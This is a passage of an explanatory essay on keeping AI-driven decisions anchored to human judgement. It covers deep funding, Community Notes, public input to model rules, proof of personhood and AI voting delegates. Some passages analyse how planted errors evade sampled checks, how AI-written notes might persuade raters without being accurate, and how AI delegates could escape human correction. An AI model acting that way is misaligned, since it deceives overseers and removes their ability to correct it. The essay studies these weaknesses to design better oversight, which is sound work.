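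The mixture fits perfectly because one list's ratio is too low and the other's is too high. If both ratios had been below 3, no mixture of the lists could have reached 3, so mixing helps most when the entrants make different mistakes. A perfect score on one comparison is also weak evidence that a list is accurate, since a list that gave 0.01 to A, 0.03 to B and the remaining 0.96 to a friend of its author would fit this juror's answer exactly. The jury has to make enough comparisons, involving enough different contributions, to expose such a list.

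### Futarchy and deep funding

Distilled human judgement resembles futarchy, an older proposal by the economist Robin Hanson in which people vote on what they want and bet on how to get it. A town deciding whether to build a bus lane could vote to judge the decision by the average journey time a year later. Traders would then bet on what that time would be with and without the lane, and the town would choose the option with the shorter forecast journey time. It would cancel all bets on the other option and return the stakes. Buterin points out that the traders could be AI systems.

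Success is judged only by what the town measures, so if journeys became shorter because buses stopped serving a distant estate, that would count as a success. The forecasts can also mislead. If traders expect the town to build the lane only in a recession, when the roads are emptier anyway, they will forecast short journeys with the lane even if the lane doesn't shorten them.

Deep funding applies distilled human judgement to the software behind Ethereum. Programs rely on other programs, whose developers often get no money from its users. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a network with three kinds of number: each project's share of the credit for Ethereum, its originality (how much of that credit it should keep), and how to divide the rest among the software it depends on. For example, a project with a 10 per cent share of a $350,000 fund is due $35,000. If its originality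 is 80 per cent, it keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000.

The first version of deep funding was a contest for the best list, which Yeung and colleagues explain gave entrants an incentive to submit several different lists and hope that one would win. They proposed a prediction market instead, where traders buy and sell tokens for each number and the jury's verdict later sets the tokens' value. If a project bids up its own originality to 100 per cent and the jury then sets it at 80, a token that cost the project close to a dollar pays 80 cents, and the traders who bet against it profit.

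However, the market price also decides how much money a project gets, which can make a losing bet worthwhile. One percentage point of a $350,000 fund is $3,500. A project could spend $3,500 on 100,000 of its own tokens, at an average of 3.5 cents, raising its share from 3 to 4 per cent. If the jury later values each token at 3 cents, the project loses $500 on the tokens, but its grant is $3,500 larger. Other traders could stop this by selling, if they notice in time and have enough money. In his notes, also titled *Deep Funding*, the contestant David Gasquez lists such last-minute gaming among the open problems.

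#### Learning the jury's prejudices

Traders profit by predicting the jury's verdict, whether or not it is right. Yeung and colleagues write the expected verdict as *w* + *b*, where *w* is a project's true share and *b* is the jury's average bias. If jurors tend to give famous projects two percentage points too much, traders who know this will profit by adding those two points, and the market will repeat the jury's error across the whole network.

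Their remedy is to keep the jurors' identities secret during trading. Traders who can't guess the jurors' bias do best by estimating the true share, so the market may even be more accurate than the small jury that settles it. This should work for one juror's quirks, but traders can easily guess a preference that most experts in the field share. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the jurors are a varied group. Gasquez wants jurors' identities to be public so that they can build reputations.

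### What the funding rounds produced

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, tested the forecasting part first, in its 23rd round of grants (GG23) in spring 2025. Entrants had 36 hours to predict how the round would divide $1.5 million. According to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, 11 models took part and the best had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.034 for the worst entry and about 0.04 for guesswork. Guesswork is easy to beat, and the winning models used facts such as how many donors a project had in earlier rounds and how much each gave, so a fairer test would compare them with a copy of the previous round's results. The models also predicted how much money projects would raise, which may differ a lot from how much the projects deserve.

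The trial run of deep funding, which ended in late 2025, added human judges. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports about 700 expert comparisons of 45 repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code. The contest drew 30 entries, and the winning model's predictions determined how real money was divided. In a parallel market, traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. Of ten model builders who got a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers put in about $44,000 to keep the market going and got back about $38,000, so the information cost them roughly $6,000.

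The next round (GG24) was the larger test, with $350,000 to divide among 98 repositories and their dependencies. While the round was still open, the operators reported about 500 evaluations from 50 people, but only $1,500 in trades. This was less than 0.5% of the money to be divided, which suggests that few people with good information were trading.

#### Trouble with the jury

Allan Niemerg, who rebuilt the jurors' software for GG24, analysed the trial data in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. Jurors disagreed about which of two projects was more valuable 40 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. If each question had a right answer and the jurors erred independently, two jurors who were each right 72 per cent of the time would disagree this often, and combining several jurors' answers would improve accuracy. But some of the disagreement probably came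 from different ideas of what is valuable, in which case the models have no single right answer to learn.

Niemerg also concluded that jurors exaggerated. They typically said one project was worth five times the other, but the shares that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. Disagreement among jurors could explain part of this gap. If three jurors rate A five times as highly as B and two rate B five times as highly as A, the best fit under the squared formula makes A only 1.4 times as valuable as B, even if no juror exaggerated.

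Extreme answers do more damage. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Solidity ended up with about a quarter of all the funding, and the juror had no way of seeing this effect. Under the squared formula, a list in which Solidity is worth 10 times as much as Remix would get a penalty of about 21 from this one answer, as much as from 44 answers that it missed by a factor of two each.

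Statisticians limit the influence of such answers with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but makes the penalty for large ones grow only in proportion to their size. If the formula switches between the two at a difference of 1 in the logarithm, the extreme answer counts as much as 17 ordinary ones. Organisers have to choose the formula and the switching point, and both affect who gets paid. Gasquez notes that in the pilot, which used the Huber loss, one repository of proposals for changing Ethereum got 30 per cent, more than jurors thought reasonable.

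Good jurors were also hard to find. Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation publicised the new software, but after about three months only around 20 people had completed the whole process. Niemerg got the best data when a colleague sat down with software maintainers to go through the questions, which can't be done for thousands of projects. He blames a lack of motivation more than the new software, and suggests refusing funds to any project that doesn't supply an evaluator.

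#### AI advice to the jury

To make the task easier, the new software showed jurors an AI-written summary of each project and an AI's opinion of which of the two was more valuable and by how much. Jurors liked the summaries best. But Niemerg had told the AI where each project stood in an existing ranking, so that the wording of its summary would match the project's position. He had also told it to depart from that ranking in fewer than 10 per cent of its recommendations. The ranking came from Gasquez, who had won the GG23 contest and also entered GG24.

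The jury's answers are supposed to be an independent standard for judging the AI systems that enter. If jurors lean towards an AI's suggestion, models that resemble that AI get better scores without being more accurate. Niemerg meant the suggestion as one informed view for jurors to argue with, and nobody has reported how much it changed their answers. The organisers could measure this by hiding the suggestion from half the jurors, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups.

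People who knew a project well did improve on the AI's work. Maintainers got a table of their project's dependencies with the AI's figures already filled in, and typically corrected four to seven of perhaps 70 entries. One argued for much more weight because of upcoming work on Ethereum that the AI didn't know about. The AI may have been right about the other entries, or the maintainers may not have checked them closely.

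#### What the entrants learned to predict

The GG24 contest scored entrants by adding up the differences between the funding shares they predicted and those derived from the jury's answers. One entrant, who posts as i-anasop in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, scored 0.477 on projects the model had not seen in training. Half of that total, or roughly a quarter of the fund, would go to the wrong projects by the jury's standard.

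The same entrant found that projects with more software depending on them tended to get slightly lower shares from the jury, with a rank correlation of −0.13. With 98 projects, this is too weak to distinguish from no relation. Still, it suggests that the jury did not simply follow the number of dependent projects. Jurors valued the programs that run Ethereum and its written specifications most highly, and few other projects depend on either in their code.

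Some entrants concentrated on the scoring formula. Another contributor to *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* adjusted a model to fit 162 known jury comparisons and reduced its error from 1.037 to 0.910. The 98 projects can form 4,753 pairs, so a model that fits 162 of them better may only have learned those jurors' quirks. In the trial run, a contestant, Alex, had explained in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that he preferred optimising for the leaderboard score to predicting human taste. The contest rewards this approach, so the organisers need to keep enough jury comparisons hidden that entrants can only score well by predicting the jurors' preferences.

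The rounds show that the mechanism runs and that models can partly predict a jury, but not that it divides money better than a committee would. Gasquez complains that nobody has defined a test of whether the final shares are right, and asks why the organisers don't pay projects directly from the jury's comparisons if they have enough of them. A reader of the GG23 retrospective had seen no demand from funders for simulated rounds. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*, Buterin praised deep funding for rewarding merit and using AI without taking control away from people. But he thought it belonged to a "stable era", since it assumes that a large community will agree to put its money into one mechanism.

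### Is checking easier than solving?

Buterin compares these designs to a sudoku, which is hard to solve but easy to check. Mathematical proofs are similar if a computer can verify each step. In deep funding, however, a juror checking whether one project deserves three times as much credit as another has to study both, just as someone answering from scratch would. The GG24 operators allow two to 20 minutes per question. Deep funding saves human effort almost entirely by asking the jury very few questions.

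A small sample is a good way to tell which of two lists is better overall, but it gives much weaker assurance about the million answers as a whole. Suppose the jury checks 100 at random and finds them all correct. If 2.95 per cent of the million were wrong, the jury would still have a 5 per cent chance of drawing 100 correct ones (0.9705¹⁰⁰). So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the foundation can't rule out an error rate of nearly 3 per cent, or almost 30,000 wrong answers.

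Deliberate errors are even harder to catch. An entrant might answer honestly on all but ten questions and favour his own projects on those ten. A random sample of 100 answers will miss all ten 99.9 per cent of the time. To have an even chance of finding at least one, the jury would have to check about 67,000 answers. The ten errors also barely affect his score, so he has little to lose by including them.

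If his list makes up only 30 per cent of the final mixture, the other lists dilute his false answers, which limits the damage. The foundation can also check large payments more often than small ones, so that he can steal only small sums without much risk. These defences are reasonable for money, which he has to take in amounts that someone can count. They would be much less useful for an AI system that approves laboratory orders, where a single wrong answer could be catastrophic.

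#### Paid challenges

Buterin's reply, in his September 2025 post, is to let anyone trigger a check of a suspicious answer, on which a human jury would then rule. In Yeung and colleagues' version, anyone who thinks a project's share is wrong can bet against it or pay for a jury to evaluate it. They expect few people to pay, because the threat of a ruling should deter manipulation.

A challenge can target one of the ten planted errors directly rather than relying on luck, so it solves the sampling problem if someone knows where to look. Challengers also need a reward, because the victims might not bother without one. A project that inflates its share of the GG24 fund by one percentage point takes $3,500 from 97 others, or about $36 from each, and nobody would risk a $200 deposit to recover that. If a challenger who deposits $200 gets it back plus $300 when the jury agrees with her, a challenge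 is worthwhile once she is more than 40 per cent sure of winning.

Challenges also work poorly for errors that nobody recognises, including errors shared by the AI systems that wrote the list and those that search it. The jury's time is limited, so a rich challenger could fill it with pointless cases and delay real ones. A higher deposit would discourage this but also shut out poorer challengers.

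### Community Notes

The social network X runs a much larger system in which people judge what AI writes. Its Community Notes are short corrections or additions that appear under misleading posts. Volunteers write them and other volunteers rate them. In July 2025 X began a pilot that also let AI programs write notes, but only people could rate them.

A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear, so the system looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. In simplified form, its formula predicts each rating as

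average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

and publishes notes whose helpfulness is high enough. Take two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, equally generous raters, and ratings of 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful around an average of 0.5. If everyone in the first camp likes a note and everyone in the second dislikes it, a slant of 0.5 explains all the ratings, and its helpfulness is 0. A note that three quarters of each camp like has no slant and a helpfulness of 0.25. If the first camp supplies 80 per cent of the raters, the first note would win a simple vote by 80 per cent to 75, but the formula still prefers the second.

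This is a stronger check than sampling, because no AI-written note appears until a varied group of people have rated it. It also directly uses the differences between people, as the anchor argument requires. However, human attention limits the output. Most notes never get enough agreement to appear, and AI programs can write far more notes than volunteers can read.

"Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs" (2025), whose authors include members of the Community Notes team, supports this division of labour but warns that AI may learn to write notes that convince raters without being accurate, and that human writers may lose interest. Agreement between opposing camps also doesn't prove that a note is true, since both sides can believe the same mistake.

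The volunteers decide individual cases, but the system is still politically centralised because X writes the formula, sets the threshold and can end the programme.

### Public input into a model's rules

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, used public input to steer a model's training. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. For the experiment, about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

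The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a public constitution, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, and trained one model on each. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. A fairly small amount of human input had therefore changed how a model behaved.

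But the organisers chose the participants, removed some of their statements, and merged and reworded others for use in training. They also left out proposals that divided the public, such as whether individual liberty should come before collective welfare, so people had the least influence on the questions where their diversity mattered most. The experiment also lacked the open market in Buterin's design. Anthropic owned the only model involved, and nothing obliged it to use the public's version in its products.

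### Who picks the jury and the questions?

In GG24, anyone with an ENS name, a readable name for an Ethereum account, could submit judgements. But a three-person "meta jury" could overrule all the other jurors, because it decided which judgements counted based on whether the reasons given were good enough. New members needed votes from two of the three to join. One of the three was an operator of the round, and the other two came from the Dev Tools Guild, whose repositories were among those competing for the money. The operators describe the meta jury as a stopgap, acknowledge that it holds significant power and ask for suggestions.

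Whoever selects the candidates also has power. The operators carried over 44 repositories from the trial without further checks and gathered another 201. The winning model from the trial selected the best 80 of the 201, and the operators then removed 27 of those by hand because they were inactive or unsuitable. They also added the repository that runs deep funding itself, to help the mechanism pay for its own upkeep. The jury never saw the 121 projects that the model rejected, so it could not correct a mistake about any of them.

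Funders can even keep much of their control by choosing among the results afterwards. The GG23 retrospective recommends producing separate lists from a jury, a contest and a market, then letting decision-makers choose the one closest to their preferences. It acknowledges that no one has yet worked out how to stop them from choosing the list that favours their associates.

Niemerg's plan to require an evaluator from every project would bring in at least 98 people with relevant knowledge, about twice as many as in the trial, but they would all have money at stake. The organisers could stop evaluators from judging comparisons that involve their own project, but an evaluator could still mark down a close competitor.

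A foundation could reduce its influence by publishing every judgement, including the rejected ones, and by choosing both the questions and the jurors by public lottery. Jurors chosen by lot would know less about software than volunteers from the field, so they would need more time and independent advice. The lottery would also need a register that lists every eligible person exactly once.

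## Whether the input comes from real and separate people

Any scheme that anchors AI to human input must be able to count the people providing it. Averaging many opinions cancels errors only if the opinions come from different people. Similarly, a veto spread over ten thousand accounts gives no protection if one person controls most of them.

A Sybil attack is one actor posing as many participants to gain their combined influence. Suppose 101 real people vote on a proposal, with 60 in favour and 41 against. An opponent who adds 20 fake accounts wins by 61 to 60. Drawing a jury by lot doesn't help if the fakes are on the register. If the register held 1,000 real people and 4,000 fakes, fakes would fill at least seven of the jury's 12 seats about 98 per cent of the time.

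In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission took public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. An investigation by New York's attorney general found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of the fakes, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Today a language model could word each comment differently, which would make the fakes much harder to spot.

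### Ways to prove that an account is a person

Proof of personhood is a method of showing that an account belongs to one real and distinct person. Governments already issue documents that come close, but a passport shows the holder's name, nationality and date of birth to anyone who checks it. Software can hide these details with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. Buterin's *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) explains how this works:

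1. The user's phone holds a secret number.
2. A public register lists a scrambled version of that number, from which nobody can work out the original.
3. To join a forum, the phone scrambles the secret together with the forum's name, which produces an account ID.
4. The phone proves that the ID comes from one of the secrets on the register, without revealing which one.

Each secret yields only one ID per forum, and two forums can't tell whether their IDs belong to the same person. But the method can't help people who have no documents, and *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 850 million such people. A government can also refuse someone a passport, or issue millions of false ones to sway an online vote.

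World ID, from a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman called Tools for Humanity, scans people's eyes instead of checking their passports. According to the company's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, a device called the Orb photographs the user's face and eyes, turns the iris into a code and checks that the person has never enrolled. It then encrypts the images and sends them to the user's phone. In *The Orb's Eye*, the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US defence research centre, warns that whoever controls where the Orbs go would gain a framework for tracking people across borders.

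Vouching needs no central issuer, because members of a community confirm one another. IPTF's *Resilient plural identity* points out that vouching takes little effort but is easy to forge at scale. A thousand fake accounts can vouch for each other, so the useful evidence is how many real people outside the group vouch for anyone in it. The service Human Passport combines weak signals like these into a score, which gives some power to whoever decides how much each signal counts.

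Adler and colleagues set out requirements that any of these methods could meet. An issuer of personhood credentials gives each person at most one, and neither the issuer nor the services that accept it can trace what the holder does with it. The design relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. They also want several issuers, so that no single issuer could shut anyone out completely. With five issuers, one person could hold five credentials and cast at most five votes. They acknowledge that an issuer could still create fraudulent credentials for its own use.

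| Proof | Who issues it | What a service learns | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | A government | The holder's legal identity | The government, and services that keep copies |
| Passport with a zero-knowledge proof | A government | That the holder has a valid passport | The government |
| World ID | Tools for Humanity | That the holder has enrolled once | The company |
| Vouching | Other members | Often, who knows whom | Well-connected members and whoever designs the score |
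| Personhood credentials | Several institutions | That the holder has a credential | The issuers, and large services that choose which issuers to accept |

#### World ID in 2026

World ID is the most ambitious of these schemes in operation, but it still covers few people. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reported that it had about 26 million accounts in April 2025, but only 12.35 million holders had scanned their eyes. A year later, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gave the company's figure as 17.9 million, about one in 450 of the world's population. This figure presumably counts only verified people, since it is lower than the 2025 total for accounts.

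In June 2026 the company laid off staff and decided to focus on business customers in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* adds that regulators in several countries, including Spain, Brazil and Kenya, had resisted the project. Singal's (2026) *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* reports that the company was offering its checks to banks by October. World also sells AgentKit, which lets AI agents act on behalf of verified people. A service that uses AgentKit can confirm that an agent acts for a real person, but not how much that person influenced its decisions.

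### Buterin's case against one identity per person

Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks in ZK-based one-ID-per-person systems* also covers a 2025 post by Buterin, who agrees that voting systems need some way to count people. He objects to a strict limit of one identity per person, even with zero-knowledge proofs. Many people keep one account under their own name and another for things they can't safely say in public, and the limit would take away that protection. A government or an employer could also force someone to hand over the secret number, which would reveal all their accounts at once. Any error, such as a scanner failing to read an injured eye, would lock a person out with no alternative.

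Charging for accounts would avoid these problems but favour the rich. Someone with ten times the money could buy ten times the votes, and would also have ten times as much at stake in the result. Buterin reasons that this person would have a hundred times as much to gain from voting, and concludes that *N* identities should cost *N*². If one cost a dollar, ten would cost $100 and a thousand would cost $1 million.

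No existing system works like this, but Buterin thinks a mixture of competing IDs comes close. Most people can get two or three kinds of ID, and each further one takes more effort. The mixture works only as long as no single kind becomes so common that services can demand it from everyone.

However, a rising price doesn't stop an attacker from paying other people to use their identities. Using the identities of a thousand people at $5 each would cost him $5,000, instead of $1 million to acquire a thousand himself. A strict limit of one identity per person doesn't stop this either, because every one of those identities is genuine.

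### Real people with borrowed answers

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a person can verify many accounts and hand them to an AI. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. If credentials expire and holders must regularly prove themselves again, anyone renting a credential has to keep going back to its owner, which makes renting more expensive but not impossible.

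Overturning a vote takes fewer bribes than fake accounts. The opponent who needed 20 fake accounts to overturn a vote of 60 to 41 needs to bribe only ten people, because each bribed voter also takes a vote away from the other side.

Polling booths discourage vote buying because a voter can't prove to the buyer how she voted. If she votes on her phone, the buyer can watch, and so can a violent husband or an employer. Some digital voting systems let people secretly replace an earlier vote, so the buyer can't know whether the vote he paid for still counts. This fails if he keeps her phone until voting closes.

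People can also give up their judgement without any pressure. Suppose 100 verified people each estimate what a project is worth, and 60 of them paste in the same assistant's answer. Even if the other 40 are independent and everyone is equally accurate, the average of all 100 estimates is only as accurate as the average of 2.7 independent ones. The accuracy would be exactly the same if the 60 accounts were fakes run by one attacker. No proof of personhood can detect this copying. Organisers could have a jury of 12 answer in a room without devices, but that is hardly practical for a large electorate.

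### Personal AIs that vote for their owners

In February 2026, Buterin proposed letting AI vote openly on people's behalf. Each member of a DAO would have a personal AI that learned her preferences from her past actions and voted accordingly. It would ask her only about important questions on which it was unsure of her view. If a DAO put 200 proposals a year to its members and each took half an hour to study, a member would need 100 hours to study them all, or five hours if her AI referred only ten to her. For members who wouldn't otherwise vote, even an imperfect AI might be better than no vote at all.

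*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) gives a mathematical model of an artificial delegate for absent voters. Each option has scores for qualities such as low cost and impact, and each voter gives these qualities weights that add up to 1. For example, if a plan scores 0.8 for low cost and 0.3 for impact, a voter who weights them 0.7 and 0.3 would give it 0.65. The delegate estimates an absent voter's weights from her past votes, then predicts which options she would approve. This makes sense if her priorities are stable and the qualities cover what she cares about. But the people who rarely vote need the delegate most, and it has few past votes from which to estimate their weights.

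In *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, the BeTrueCore project replied that people should cast their own votes. Under its design, people vote in secret, nobody sees results until a fixed hour, and AI agents can read but not vote. Hiding the early results would keep people from following the crowd. However, participants would have to make seven decisions a day, the burden Buterin wanted to remove. The design also weights votes by the supposed quality of each person's ethical judgement, so someone has to define that quality. BeTrueCore has not built the system, and part of its case rests on contested claims that random-number generators respond to world events. Its objection to delegation is still reasonable, because a person whose AI interprets her values no longer expresses them herself.

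The AI also needs instructions on whether to vote as its owner would or as it thinks she should. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) calls the first kind of AI a delegate and the second a trustee, and argues for considering trustees because a model may be better informed than its owner. A trustee would be a poor anchor because it replaces her judgement with its own whenever they disagree.

Owners may not notice when an AI represents them badly. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could let an AI choose for them based on either their written instructions or their earlier choices. For about three quarters of them, the AI that learned from earlier choices matched their preferences at least as well as the one that followed written instructions. On average, those who picked the AI with written instructions mistakenly believed it was the better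 match.

### How well AI stand-ins predict people

The most favourable results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and the participants also filled in surveys. The model then predicted their answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

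| Prediction based on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3 per cent |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4 per cent |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8 per cent |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 per cent |

The combined stand-ins therefore closed two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people as well as people match themselves. They also restored a little over half of the variety lost when a model has only demographic details. But the interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict what people did in games played for real money.

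*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results on new questions. The researchers gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then compared the resulting "twins" with the people on 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 out of 1, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic details and 0.734 for one given no information about the person. The correlation between people and their twins was about 0.20, so the twins captured little of how one person differed from another. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. Peng and colleagues calculated that the average answer of all the twins estimated the population's average about as well as the answers of ten real people.

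*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that stand-ins for people's personalities often stayed close to the population average. Such stand-ins can have a low average error because most people are near the average, but they reveal nothing about the individual.

The studies used different models as well as different questions, so newer models may explain part of Park and colleagues' better result. But a DAO mostly votes on new proposals, which resemble Peng and colleagues' questions more than a standard survey of political and religious attitudes. The gap may also be larger for some voters than others. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites earlier work in which models predicted majority groups better than minorities and sometimes caricatured them, although more personal information reduced the bias.

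#### Whether a population of AIs varies as people do

Mistakes about individuals matter less if they cancel out. Suppose 550 of 1,000 voters favour a proposal, and each voter's AI has a 10 per cent chance of voting the wrong way. The proposal should still get about 540 votes. But if the AIs err only for voters who favour the proposal, it should get about 495 and fail.

The predictions can be accurate for whole groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a model that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in opinion surveys 84 per cent of the time. On average, about 6 per cent of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Predicting survey results without interviewing anyone is useful for polling. But if one model can predict the total this way, a million personal AIs built on it may look like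 a million voters while adding little to that prediction.

AI populations can also lack whole types of people. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) had 540 agents from three model families draw on a shared stock of supplies. Afterwards, between 92 and 100 per cent of the agents in each family described the same cooperative strategy, and none was a free rider. In comparable tests that used a different game, about 30 per cent of people are free riders. Downes and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents having nothing at stake. However, one agent's withdrawals couldn't harm another in this experiment, so there was no reason to free-ride.

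*Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate for their users. It reports that interviewing users about the specific topic restored some of the diversity that was missing when the AIs wrote opinions on their own. These interviews take up human time, which delegation was meant to save.

### When the human anchor becomes an AI one

The more strongly AIs lean the same way, the fewer votes people can delegate to them and still be able to correct the result. Suppose 1,000 people would split evenly on a question, but a shared fault makes their AIs split 52 to 48. If AIs cast 500 of the votes, they produce a lead of 20, and the 500 people who vote for themselves can overturn it with just over 52 per cent. If AIs cast 900, the lead is 36, and the remaining 100 people have to split at least 69 to 31. Once AIs cast more than about 96 per cent of the votes, the remaining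 people can't overturn the lead even if they all vote against it. With a larger fault that splits the AIs 60 to 40, that threshold falls to about 83 per cent.

Under Buterin's proposal, the share of input that comes from people varies by question, because people decide only the questions that their AIs refer to them and the AIs decide the rest. An AI that is confident but wrong won't ask its owner, who therefore never sees the questions on which it most needs correcting. If all the AIs share that misplaced confidence, no owner sees those questions.

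An independent rule for choosing questions would help. Suppose a lottery assigns each of the 1,000 owners ten of the year's 200 proposals, and they answer before they see how their AIs would vote. This takes each owner five hours and provides 50 human answers to every proposal. If those answers differ sharply from the AIs' votes, the DAO can put the question to everyone. Fifty answers would be too few to detect a small difference between owners and AIs on a single proposal, but all 10,000 together could reveal one that recurs.

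People could delegate most of their votes and still be the anchor if such a check were in place. Without it, the AIs become the anchor once they both cast most of the votes and choose which questions their owners see. The owners could still switch their AIs off, but they would have to learn from another source that something was wrong.

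## Whether people and AI judge better together than apart

Collecting answers from real and separate people takes time and money, which should be partly justified by the mistakes they catch that the AI would otherwise make. The standard for success is complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This is harder to reach than augmentation, which requires only that the AI help the person. Suppose a doctor gets 60 per cent of diagnoses right, a model gets 80 per cent, and the doctor gets 75 per cent with the model's advice. This is augmentation, because the advice helps the doctor, but not complementarity, because the model does better alone.

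### When a second judge helps

The formula for the effective number of judges assumes that all the judges are equally accurate. An AI and a person rarely are, and a second opinion from a much weaker judge can make the result worse. Suppose both estimate the price a house will fetch, and neither is too high or too low on average. The AI's errors have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical size) of *a*, the person's have one of *h*, and the correlation between them is *r*. If a combined estimate gives the person a weight of *w* and the AI the rest, its error variance is

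*w*²*h*² + (1 − *w*)²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rah*

When *w* is 0, the estimate is the AI's alone and the variance is *a*². Giving the person a very small weight changes the variance by about 2*w*(*rah* − *a*²), which is a reduction only if *rh* is smaller than *a*. The person therefore adds information only if

*r* < *a*/*h*

and the best weight for her is

(*a*² − *rah*) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2*rah*)

With *a* = 1 and *r* = 0.3, the results are:

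| Size of the person's errors (*h*) | *a*/*h* | Best weight for the person | Cut in error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 35 per cent |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 13 per cent |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.1 per cent |
| 4 | 0.25 | None | None |

A person whose errors are twice the size of the AI's still helps a little, but one whose errors are four times the size adds almost nothing. The best weight for her estimate is then slightly negative, which moves the combined estimate away from hers and cuts the variance by only 0.3 per cent. Making different mistakes from the AI can matter more than skill. If the person with *h* = 4 made errors unrelated to the AI's, the best weight for her estimate would be 0.06 and the variance would fall by 6 per cent, more than with the person who is twice as accurate but whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the AI's.

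The wrong weight can easily add more error than the person's estimate removes. With *h* = 2, giving her estimate any weight above 0.21 makes the combined estimate worse than the AI's alone. If she averages her estimate with the AI's on every house, her error variance falls from 4 to 1.55, but the AI's own variance is 1, so she would have done better to copy its estimates.

### Two reviews of the experiments

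Most experiments have found the same pattern as that example. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in performance in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the two working alone.

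When people were the better judges, people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

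Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Another possible reason is the weight each opinion gets, as in the house example. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. A person deciding this way may well give her own opinion a large weight, which does little harm if she is the better judge but a lot if she isn't.

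The standard is slightly harsh, since researchers identify the better of the person and the AI after seeing the results, while an employer may have to guess. But the results of newer experiments are no better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those the combination fell 0.35 short of the better of the two. The other comparisons, more than nine in ten, couldn't show whether the person added anything to the AI.

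The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of this automated review. A second AI agent checked more, but the researchers acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors. The result is still credible because it matches the 2024 review's, which came from conventional methods and an almost entirely different set of studies.

Both reviews offer some support for Buterin's preference for collaboration over checking finished output. In the 2024 review, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone at choosing between set options (−0.27), but possibly better at creating something (0.19, which could be due to chance). Only three of its experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. The newer review found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may also differ from the rest in other ways.

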